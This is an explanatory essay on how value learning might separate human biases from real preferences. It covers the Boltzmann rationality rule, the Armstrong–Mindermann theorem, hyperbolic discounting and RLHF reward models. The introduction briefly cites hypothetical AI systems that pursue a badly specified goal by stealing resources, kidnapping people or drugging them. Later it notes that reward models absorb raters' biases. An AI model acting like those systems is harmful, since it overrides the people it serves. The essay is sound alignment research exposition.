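# Telling human biases from human preferences in value learning, and how each mistake affects final goals

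## What value learning infers, and the two mistakes it can make

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings and statements. Programmers could instead write the goal themselves, but this is hard even when the goal sounds simple. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers a very capable system whose task is to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources for the project or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares also discusses an early proposal to give a system the goal of producing as many signs of human happiness as it could recognise in faces, voices and posture. The system would score highest by mass-producing cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser, and if dolls were banned, it would turn to another method, such as drugging people. Writing a rule for spotting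 cats in videos is about as hopeless, yet a program can learn to spot them from labelled examples. Researchers in value learning hope that a similar approach works for human values.

The examples have to come from people, though, and people regularly do things they regret. A value learner therefore has to work out which parts of someone's behaviour express what that person wants and which get in the way.

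### Reward functions, policies and planners

The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way, from what someone does to the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for the case where the observed behaviour is already optimal. Even there they ran into an ambiguity, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. (One that gives everything a zero makes every policy optimal.)

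Suppose a woman buys a bag of crisps every evening but says she would rather not, so her behaviour may well not be optimal. Her policy for snacks is to buy crisps whenever she is in the shop in the evening. A shopping assistant that copied this policy would order a bag a day and predict her behaviour almost perfectly. Why would it need her reward function?

Copying human behaviour is enough when a system only needs to match a person, such as by parking a car as well as a good driver, but not when people want it to do better than they do. In a post on inferring goals from behaviour, Paul Christiano observes that the usual machine learning rule that a more accurate model is better then leads to "human mimicry and no farther". A system that infers that a chess player is trying to win can look for moves the player never found, while a copy would repeat the player's blunders. Armstrong and Mindermann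 (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward function carries over better to new environments than a policy and is easier to interpret.

We know the goal of chess, so we can tell a blunder from a good move. With the crisps, nobody has told the assistant the goal, so it has to infer the woman's reward function and, at the same time, the procedure that turns that function into her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this procedure the planner. It contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function together make one candidate explanation of behaviour, called a planner-reward pair.

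Two such pairs could explain why the woman in the shop buys the crisps. Her reward function may rank an evening with crisps above one without, and her planner competently gets her what she values. Or her reward function may rank the evening without crisps higher, but her planner picks whatever is tempting and within reach. Her preference is what her own reward function favours, and a bias is a systematic departure from what would best serve that function. A system that only copies her behaviour doesn't have to choose between these explanations, but an assistant meant to improve on it does, because its model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", determines which parts of her policy to keep and which to discard.

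### The Boltzmann rule

Most work in the field fills in the planner with a single assumption, Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often than worse ones, and their errors are random. For two options A and B, the probability that a person picks A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably a person picks the better option. If option A is better by 2, the person picks it about 88% of the time with β = 1 and about 55% of the time with β = 0.1. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit, the chance of error falls to zero. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces how several research groups converged on this model, and how others then extended it from demonstrations of a task to comparisons, corrections and presses of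 an emergency stop button. Many of these groups set β to 1 or to some other fixed value.

Only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula. A difference of 20 with β = 0.1 gives the same 88% as a difference of 2 with β = 1. So unless we have another way to determine β, we cannot tell from choices between two options whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

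The rule works well when people slip occasionally. Suppose the woman bought crisps on two evenings out of ten. With β = 1, the reward difference that best fits her record is about 1.4 in favour of an evening without crisps. The two lapses reduce the estimated difference but don't reverse it, which seems right.

In fact she buys them every evening. Suppose that going without is better for her by 2. On the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she then has a 12% chance of buying crisps by mistake on any given evening, and a chance of about six in ten billion of doing so ten evenings in a row. If crisps are better by 2, ten purchases in a row have a chance of 28%. The ten evenings therefore favour a taste for crisps by nearly 500 million to one, and a learner that began almost certain she would rather abstain would soon be almost certain of the opposite. A lower β slows this change but doesn't reverse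 it. At β = 0.1 the ten evenings favour a taste for crisps by only about seven to one, but a hundred evenings bring the odds back to nearly 500 million to one.

The Boltzmann rule treats errors on different evenings as independent, so they should cancel out over time, but errors with a persistent cause do not. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows the same flaw with an example in which a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The learner already knows that the person's reward depends on the length of the route. On the fifth day, the rule still predicts route B with high confidence because it ignores the earlier days. The rule cannot learn a habit when the reward function is fixed, and when the reward function has to be inferred, as in value learning, it misinterprets the habit as a preference.

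*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans later simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational agent in her position would do the work on day one or never. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise put a very high probability on Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it, the same learner attributed her behaviour over all nine days to heavy randomness, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that also allowed for a tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards never put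 a high probability on her not caring. Because this is a simulation of one invented person, it shows how the error arises but not how common it is.

The simple rule has a partial defence. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to each person's data, instead of assuming a default, improved the inferred rewards even when the errors were systematic, partly because a low β keeps a learner from becoming overconfident. But for somebody who errs every evening, a low β does little more than delay the point at which the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward.

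### Bias read as preference, preference read as bias

If temptation is leading the woman to act against her values, an assistant that infers from her purchases that she wants crisps, and keeps her cupboard full of them, has mistaken a bias for a preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a party guest absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of potato chips and a well-meaning host refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues model such a person as two selves, an impulsive one that eats whichever chip comes next and a forward-looking one with some number of chips in mind. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is an assumption of the model, and observing how many chips the guest eats could not establish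 it.

Now suppose instead that the woman likes her crisps and thinks a bag at the end of the day is worth having, but says she would rather not because that is what people say about crisps. An assistant that hides them or leaves them off the shopping list has mistaken a preference for a bias. Her own statement doesn't prevent this mistake, because speech is also behaviour that embarrassment and habit can influence. A learner has to decide how far to trust it, as it does with purchases. In a similar example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a host should refill an empty salad bowl, and one who grew suspicious of every food that guests finished would serve them badly.

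In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview by Davey (2018), Owain Evans illustrates the difficulty with someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute party. He asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" A learner that more readily attributes behaviour to bias will less often mistake a bias for a preference, for example by stocking unwanted crisps, but it will more often overrule people who meant what they did. Guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely, so no simple policy of caution avoids both.

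### What a mistake can change

When a system like this goes wrong, it is easy to confuse the woman's own goals, the AI system's learned objective (the reward function it ends up with and optimises), and the system's skill at pursuing that objective.

A wrong inference about the woman directly changes the assistant's learned objective. It does not in itself change what she wants, although years of living with a full cupboard might. Skill is separate from the objective, and more of it helps her if the objective is right but harms her if it is wrong. An assistant with the right objective and little skill could suggest a walk home that happens to pass the shop. One with the wrong objective and a great deal of skill could find the cheapest supplier and time the delivery for when she is hungriest.

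*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Soares explains why a system would not correct itself merely because it understood that its makers intended something different. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this knowledge does not turn them against contraception. Similarly, a system skilled enough to work out what its makers meant would act on it only if its objective led it to.

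The difference between final and instrumental goals also matters for the crisps. The woman may want to avoid them only for the sake of her health, which she wants for itself. The assistant could have supplying crisps as a final goal, or it could supply them only as a means to her satisfaction and stop on learning that they leave her dissatisfied. Whether misreading a bias changes a system's final goals or only makes it worse at pursuing them depends a good deal on which kind of goal the system has learned.

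The standard measure of the damage is regret, which is the value lost, by the true reward function, compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R), where V\*(R) is the expected total reward under the best policy for the reward function R and V^π(R) is the expected total under the policy π that the system actually follows. If an evening without crisps scores 2 higher on the woman's reward function, and the assistant supplies crisps when it could have brought about an evening without them, the regret is 2 an evening, or 14 a week. Researchers need the true reward function to calculate regret. They have it in simulations, where they wrote it themselves, and in experiments where they tell participants what to aim for, but not for a woman in a shop.

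### The same problem in language models

For most deployed language models, this problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good human-written answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. The formula for fitting the reward model is the Boltzmann rule for two options, and it has the same weakness. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed β treats human error as uniform random noise,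 so systematic biases end up in the reward model and the language model may reproduce or amplify them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two familiar examples, which are that longer answers look more helpful to raters and that raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. Some users do want the detail in long answers, so marking those answers down would discard a real preference.

### Five positions

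Researchers disagree about whether and how anyone can separate biases from preferences. One position is that behaviour alone can never be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, so somebody has to add a normative assumption about what counts as rational or valuable, which observation cannot supply. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman represent the view that researchers should build known biases, such as the pull of immediate rewards, into the model of the human they use to infer preferences. Others hold that a system can learn or detect the biases from data, whether by inferring people's shortcomings together with their goals, as Rohin Shah describes on the podcast AXRP (2020), or by having a language model flag suspect comparisons, as Horter and colleagues do. Sceptics reply that there may be no bias-free preference to find,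 and Christiano suspects that cognitive scientists would call the question of what a person is really optimising badly posed. Still others think systems should learn values directly, working alongside people and staying open to their correction, so that if a system misreads the woman and her crisps, she can correct it.

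## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

Watching the woman eat crisps on ten evenings doesn't show whether she wants them or gives in to them. In a 2018 paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the question stays open however much more of her behaviour the learner sees, including what she buys on holiday, what she does when the shop runs out, and whether she goes out of her way to avoid the shelf. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's account of the result to machine learning researchers, asked whether a system could learn people's biases and rewards together, and answered, "Not without more assumptions."

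### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In the proof, R is a reward function with scores between −1 and 1, π is a policy that picks one action in each situation (or state), and p is a planner. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the woman's policy if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π in full, including what she would do in shops she will never enter. It can therefore predict her perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

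Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, we can choose p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. For example, the claim that the woman's only wish in life is to swim the Channel fits her behaviour exactly if it is paired with a planner that sends her to the crisps shelf every evening regardless of what she wants.

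The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. A fully competent planner fits her behaviour if she wants crisps, and a planner that always picks the worst option fits it if she hates them. Her behaviour restricts which planners and reward functions can be paired, but not the reward function on its own.

The same point holds for a learner that works with probabilities. To judge how well R explains her policy, it has to add up over all the planners she might have:

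P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The term P(p) is the probability, before any observation, that people plan in manner p. We cannot calculate the sum without it. Under the Boltzmann rule, which puts all of that probability on one kind of planner, ten evenings of crisps favoured a taste for them by nearly 500 million to one. If we spread the probability over other planners, the odds can take almost any value. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

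They bound the damage that a wrong choice could do with a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a learner with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The half comes from comparing the reward function R that allows the largest regret with its negative, −R, which swaps best and worst. The system's regret under R is the distance from its total reward to the highest possible total, and its regret under −R is the distance to the lowest. These distances add up to the full range, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

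On a single evening, crisps might score 1 and going without −1, or the reverse, so the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always supplies crisps risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less. This worst-case bound doesn't make the unfavourable reward function likely, but her behaviour doesn't rule it out. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in the bound, because it carries over almost unchanged from the earlier paper, and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity.

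### Three pairs that fit perfectly

Some of the silliest explanations of human behaviour are also among the simplest. This limits the use of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Many silly explanations fit any set of facts, and the razor is the usual way to rule them out. The theorem is therefore harder to dismiss than the example of the Channel swimmer suggests.

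Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them from the policy alone and call them degenerate pairs. For example, suppose the woman buys crisps in the shop in the evening but walks past them in the morning.

| Degenerate pair | What she wants | How she chooses | What a system with this learned objective would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing; every action scores 0 | She follows her policy whatever the scores | Anything at all, since every outcome scores the same |
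| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | Buying scores 1 in the evening and 0 in the morning; walking past scores the reverse | She takes the action with the highest immediate score | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
| Anti-greedy planner, the negative of that reward | Buying scores −1 in the evening and 0 in the morning; walking past scores the reverse | She takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Stop her buying crisps in the evening and get her to buy them in the morning |

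All of these pairs predict her behaviour without error. Under the greedy pair, all her actions are correct, and under the anti-greedy pair, they are all mistakes. The anti-greedy pair happens to give the answer her friends might want about crisps in the evening, but an assistant that acted on it would also try to stop her locking the front door. The assistant needed to know which of her actions are lapses, and none of the pairs contains that information.

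### Why simplicity favours them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A simplicity prior gives explanations with shorter programs a higher starting probability, typically halving it for each extra bit.

The compatible pair with the shortest program, like every compatible pair, gives the policy when its planner is run on its reward function. A little more code turns the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner ignores its input and returns the policy. In the greedy pair, the reward function gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy picks, and the planner searches for the highest score. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest one by at most this extra code, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit (Proposition 7).

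Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair of planner and reward function, the one her friends would endorse. In this pair, she values her health and her family and would rather skip the crisps, and her planner is fairly competent but weak in the evenings. Her behaviour stays the same if the reward function is negated and the planner is changed to pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. In the negated pair, she wants to be ill and estranged from her family, and her planner nearly always acts against those wants. Buying crisps is one of the few exceptions. The programs for the two pairs differ by a couple of symbols, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either. A system that gave the two equal probability and averaged their scores would get zero for everything, and would have no reason to do anything for her.

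Both propositions depend on the programming language. If a language wrote the sensible pair as the single character 0 and every other pair as millions of characters, the sensible pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "c-reasonable" language, in which converting any compatible pair into a degenerate pair or into its negative never adds more than c to its length. They argue, plausibly, that ordinary languages meet this requirement with a small c, since searching for the highest score takes one loop and negation takes one symbol. But deciding which languages count as reasonable is an old open problem, and the size of c matters. If c were 20 bits, a prior that halves with each bit could still make one pair a million times more probable than another. A referee of their draft similarly objected that if the draft's constant is large, an enormous number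 of pairs count as being among the simplest.

Changing the measure of simplicity is of limited help. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy itself. The other degenerate pairs also remain simple, provided that the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. A tight limit on the planner's complexity alone would exclude the indifferent pair, whose planner contains the whole policy, but not the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are trivial. A tight limit on the reward function's complexity alone would exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs but not the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would admit pairs that combine them, such as one that models a woman as indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the evenings.

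Armstrong had once hoped that looking for the simplest explanation of behaviour could separate bias from preference. In an earlier model of his, a pilot docks a rocket at a space station using thrusters that sometimes deliver too little thrust. These shortfalls are noise. A wrong move that the pilot immediately tries to undo is an error. A pilot who plans every approach as though the thrusters never failed, and then makes hurried corrections at the end, has a bias, in this case overconfidence. A pilot who simply enjoyed fancy manoeuvres would perform them on every flight, whereas the overconfident pilot performs them only when the thrusters fall short. With enough flights, the simplest explanation should tell these cases apart. It probably would, but only because the observer starts with a short list of things the pilot might want and ways a pilot might go wrong. The list leaves out a planner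 that ignores the pilot's wishes altogether, and this restriction contributes more to the result than simplicity does.

### The step that remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that silly pairs are simple. For Occam's razor to badly mislead a learner, the sensible pair must also be much more complex than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally rather than proving it, partly because a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair would come close to solving the whole problem.

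They argue that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Knowing that anchoring exists isn't enough to work out what these people really thought the goods were worth. The pair has to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible.

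Much of this detail also seems to come from the person judging the behaviour. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A pair that includes these judgements contains information about the judge's culture and history that the woman's own policy may not. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have searched for thousands of years without finding a simple account of human rationality.

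This reasoning has a gap. Human behaviour is complicated, so the sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If the shortest program for the woman's behaviour works by running something like her planner on something like her reward function, then the sensible pair is as short as any, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain that program. Philosophers' failure to write the pair down doesn't show otherwise. Physicists haven't finished writing down the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics. A stronger argument for the view is that the split may depend on the judge. If two reasonable judges would split the same policy differently, the policy alone cannot determine which split is correct, and somebody has to supply the information needed to choose between them.

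The referee who worried about the constant also called the draft's version of this step a strong assumption without enough support, but Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score. I think the conjecture is probably true, but it has not been proved.

Even if it is false, Propositions 7 and 8 imply that the sensible pair leads the degenerate pairs and its own negative by at most c, and more observation could not widen that lead.

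In physics, a tie like this would be harmless. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The theories make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a system that maximises one will act very differently from a system that maximises the other. A commenter on the post says we might want a system to infer that someone drinks coffee only because they can't wake up without it, and would rather not need it. By similar reasoning, a system could infer that people want heroin, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that not trying it is their mistake.

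### Why more environments do not settle it

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but this ambiguity is milder than the one in the 2018 result. Some of it makes no difference, because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rest shrinks as the learner sees more environments.

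*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem alongside its counterpart in economics, where researchers estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Suppose the woman's reward function included a bonus for entering the shop and an equal penalty for leaving. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, she would behave just as she does without them. If the shop stayed open all night, so that she never had to leave, the two reward functions would predict different behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to determine its rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

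That theorem takes the planner as given, assuming that the agent is rational apart from random shocks of a known kind. Without this assumption, the second environment is no longer enough to work out what the agent wants. If the shop moves its crisps to a branch two streets away and the woman follows them, she may want them more than anyone thought, or the temptation may be stronger than anyone thought. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what she would do in either branch, and Theorem 1 still applies to it.

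Economists know of a solution similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If the woman buys crisps on nine evenings out of ten, buying scores −0.11 and leaving scores −2.30, and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 converts these scores back into 90% and 10%. The fit is perfect, but we learn nothing new about her. To exclude such solutions, economists often assume that they already know the reward of one action in every state, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the same difficulty and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards researchers already know, so it too relies on information from outside the behaviour.

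### People judge one another's biases all the time

The woman's friends would probably agree on whether she eats crisps out of weakness or for pleasure, though they have little evidence beyond what she does and says. This raises the question of why a machine couldn't tell from the same evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to the friends too. Behaviour and simplicity alone could not have led them all to the same answer, so they must share further normative assumptions about what people tend to want and what roughly rational conduct looks like. Most of us make these assumptions without noticing. The reply seems right, but it also makes the result less bleak. If strangers regularly agree about one another's mistakes, they share many of these assumptions, and a machine might acquire them too.

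An observer who lacked our assumptions about how choices relate to preferences could go badly wrong. In the discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant imagines an alien who sees humans pass up profitable trades and concludes that they don't want to be rich. We would say that nobody had noticed the trades. Another participant suggests pointing out a trade to someone; if they take it, they probably hadn't noticed it before. This is a good test, but it assumes that people's choices show what they want more reliably when they are better informed, which the alien has no reason to believe until someone tells it.

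*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how much a system would have to be told. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples are enough. Programmers might tell the system that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often fail to think of options they have never seen. With a rough idea of what a preference is, the system could then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without those first labels, these texts are only more examples of behaviour. The system could predict that a psychologist would write "this is a bias" without treating the sentence as information about anybody's preferences.

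In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too intertwined for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. A system trained on labelled cases would form categories that matched ours on those cases but differed on others. More intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training labels left the categories ambiguous.

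Language models have changed the practical situation since 2020, because they have learned from much of the library Armstrong had in mind and can discuss anchoring or temptation fluently. This supports the optimistic scenario, at least for familiar cases. It is also consistent with the theorem, because developers who rely on a model to identify biases have decided to trust the human judgements it learned from. It is less clear whether the model's answers are reliable in unfamiliar cases.

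Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests a method that needs fewer assumptions. People don't always approve of what they do. If the same preferences underlie both a person's actions and their approval, any difference between the two must come from bias in one or the other. For example, the woman buys crisps every evening but might approve of an assistant that left them off the list. This method would narrow down the possible preferences, but someone still has to assume that the same preferences underlie both, and decide which is biased when they conflict.

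### Looking inside the decision

Theorem 1 concerns only behaviour. Two people could act identically for different reasons, and an observer who could see how they reached their decisions could perhaps tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this possibility in an appendix, using a poker hand as an example.

Alice is playing Bob at Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. She has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, and the chance of that is one in 990 if his cards are random. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold and let Bob win, or call, in which case they show their cards and the better hand takes the money.

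Perhaps she calls because she wants the money, has worked out the odds from the cards, and expects to win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his manner that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* explains that her call limits which combinations of belief and goal she could have, but does not determine either one separately. If she had wanted money and believed Bob's confident manner, or wanted Bob and trusted the odds, she would have folded.

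If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, we might be able to tell what she wants. One version of Alice calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both produce the same output, but the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* develops the example with a program that combines the two estimates into a single probability.

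However, we understand these programs because someone has given their variables helpful names. If the variable for her chance of winning were called "x17", an observer would have to work out what it stands for before drawing any conclusion about her goals. The parts of a brain have no such names. A scan might show that a circuit becomes active whenever the woman sees crisps and that its activity predicts whether she buys them, but it would not show whether to label that circuit "wants crisps" or "gives in to crisps". Looking inside does add evidence, since it can separate people whose behaviour is identical, but someone still has to supply the labels.

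If Alice is human, we could work out what she wants by watching her play more hands of poker, especially hands in which she knows Bob's cards, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede in a footnote. This works because we already assume a lot about humans, for example that she won't want money on Mondays and Bob on Tuesdays. *Figuring out what Alice wants* makes Alice non-human so that we notice when we rely on such assumptions.

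### How much an assumption can recover

If assumptions are unavoidable, we want to know how much each one lets us infer about a person's preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) answer this for a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. She learns how rewarding each choice was, but the system has data only on which choices she made.

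The weaker assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The system can then do well by simply treating her last choice as the only thing of value. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret exceeds hers by at most 1, so its average regret also shrinks towards zero.

The assistant cannot learn much else. Suppose the woman picks crisps from the first evening and never tries anything else. She would be a no-regret learner if crisps were worth 1 and every other snack 0, but also if all snacks were worth the same. No method can tell these cases apart, so the average error in the estimated rewards may never fall, however long the assistant watches her. When the shop runs out of crisps, the assistant won't know whether she would like nuts or would rather have nothing.

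The stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, while her own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Now the frequencies of her choices carry information about everything she chooses between. If we fix the rewards to add up to zero, the estimate for each option is

estimated reward = (1/β) × (log of how often she picks it − average of that log over all options)

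Suppose she takes crisps six times in ten, nuts three times and nothing once. With β = 1, the estimates are 0.83 for crisps, 0.14 for nuts and −0.96 for nothing. If she learns fast enough, the average error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, so after 10,000 evenings it is about a tenth of what it was after 100. The guarantee weakens if she rarely picks some of the options. Her random mistakes make these estimates possible, because a perfect chooser would show the system only her favourite.

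Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model describes human limits poorly, since a person who fitted it perfectly would have to estimate every reward correctly. They also leave open whether a system could guarantee a close match to a person's choice probabilities over time. For separating bias from preference, the more important limit is that both of their models allow a person to make systematic mistakes while she is learning but assume that these fade. If she still buys crisps most evenings after ten years, a system using either model will infer that she wants crisps.

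## The view that known biases should be written into the model of the human

A learner that cannot represent temptation has to treat ten years of eating crisps and regretting it as evidence that the woman likes crisps. The obvious remedy is to include known biases in the planners that the learner considers. Psychologists and economists have long described how people go wrong, often with formulas that programmers can use for this. The learner then searches for the combination of reward function and biases that best explains everything the woman does.

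Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this approach, because it only rules out inference without assumptions about the planner. The Boltzmann rule assumes one way of planning. Supporters of this approach instead spread the probability over a short list of human-like planners, and leave out those that would send the woman to the crisps whatever she wanted. They expect this to work because biases are systematic and so leave patterns. A woman who loves crisps and a woman who gives in to them may both take a bag when they are in front of the shelf, but only the one who gives in is likely to leave crisps off an order she places in the morning, or to walk home the long way to avoid the shop.

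### How a preference reverses

The standard formula for temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark down a delayed reward steeply at first and then more and more gently. A simple version is

value = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose a person can have a reward of 6 at once or a reward of 10 one step later. To her, the 6 is now worth 6 and the 10 is worth 10/2 = 5, so she takes the 6. Three steps earlier, she would have valued the 6 at 6/4 = 1.5 and the 10 at 10/5 = 2, and would have chosen the 10. Only her distance from the rewards has changed. Someone who discounted exponentially, multiplying by the same factor for each step of delay, would never switch, because the extra step reduces the value of the 10 by the same proportion at any distance.

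Suppose two learners must infer which of the two rewards she values at 10 and which at 6. Both start with even odds on the two possibilities and use the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The plain Boltzmann learner ignores delay, while the other applies the rule to discounted values.

| What she does | Plain Boltzmann learner | Learner with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sooner reward at the last moment | 55 to 1 that the sooner reward is worth more | 1.4 to 1 that the sooner reward is worth more |
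| Does so ten times | More than 200 quadrillion to 1 that the sooner reward is worth more | 23 to 1 that the sooner reward is worth more |
| Picks the later reward three steps ahead, then takes the sooner one at the last moment | Even odds | 2.1 to 1 that the later reward is worth more |
| Does so ten times | Even odds | 1,900 to 1 that the later reward is worth more |

After seeing her choose the 6 once, the plain learner is already fairly sure of the wrong answer. The learner with discounting has hardly changed its estimate, since it expects her to take the sooner reward in either case. But ten last-minute choices do mislead it somewhat. At this discount rate she should resist about one time in four, so giving in all ten times is some evidence for the wrong answer. A learner that could also raise its estimate of the discount rate would be misled less, because a stronger temptation would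 explain the ten choices. The choices she makes in advance reveal her preference, but only a learner that models discounting can use them. For the plain learner, they just cancel out her last-minute choices.

Even so, many researchers leave this bias out. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) study systems that nudge people towards a goal. They observe that researchers in the field still model those people with exponential discounting because of its mathematical properties.

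### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a learner whose model of the human included both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, and tested it on a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch.

The learner considers a large set of imaginary people. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a discount rate k, a noise level (the β of the Boltzmann rule) and a type, which says whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether she foresees it. For each imaginary person, the program works out how good every possible step would look to her:

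value of a step = reward now / (1 + k × delay) + expected value of what follows, with the delay increased by 1

The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities. Multiplying together the probabilities of the steps that the walker really took gives the likelihood of her route, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(person | steps) ∝ P(steps | person) × P(person)

The starting probabilities P(person) are uniform within fixed limits. Evans and colleagues divided each quantity into a grid of possible values and ran through every combination by computer. They also wrote each imaginary person as a short program, so a researcher can add another bias by editing the program and leave the inference to the software.

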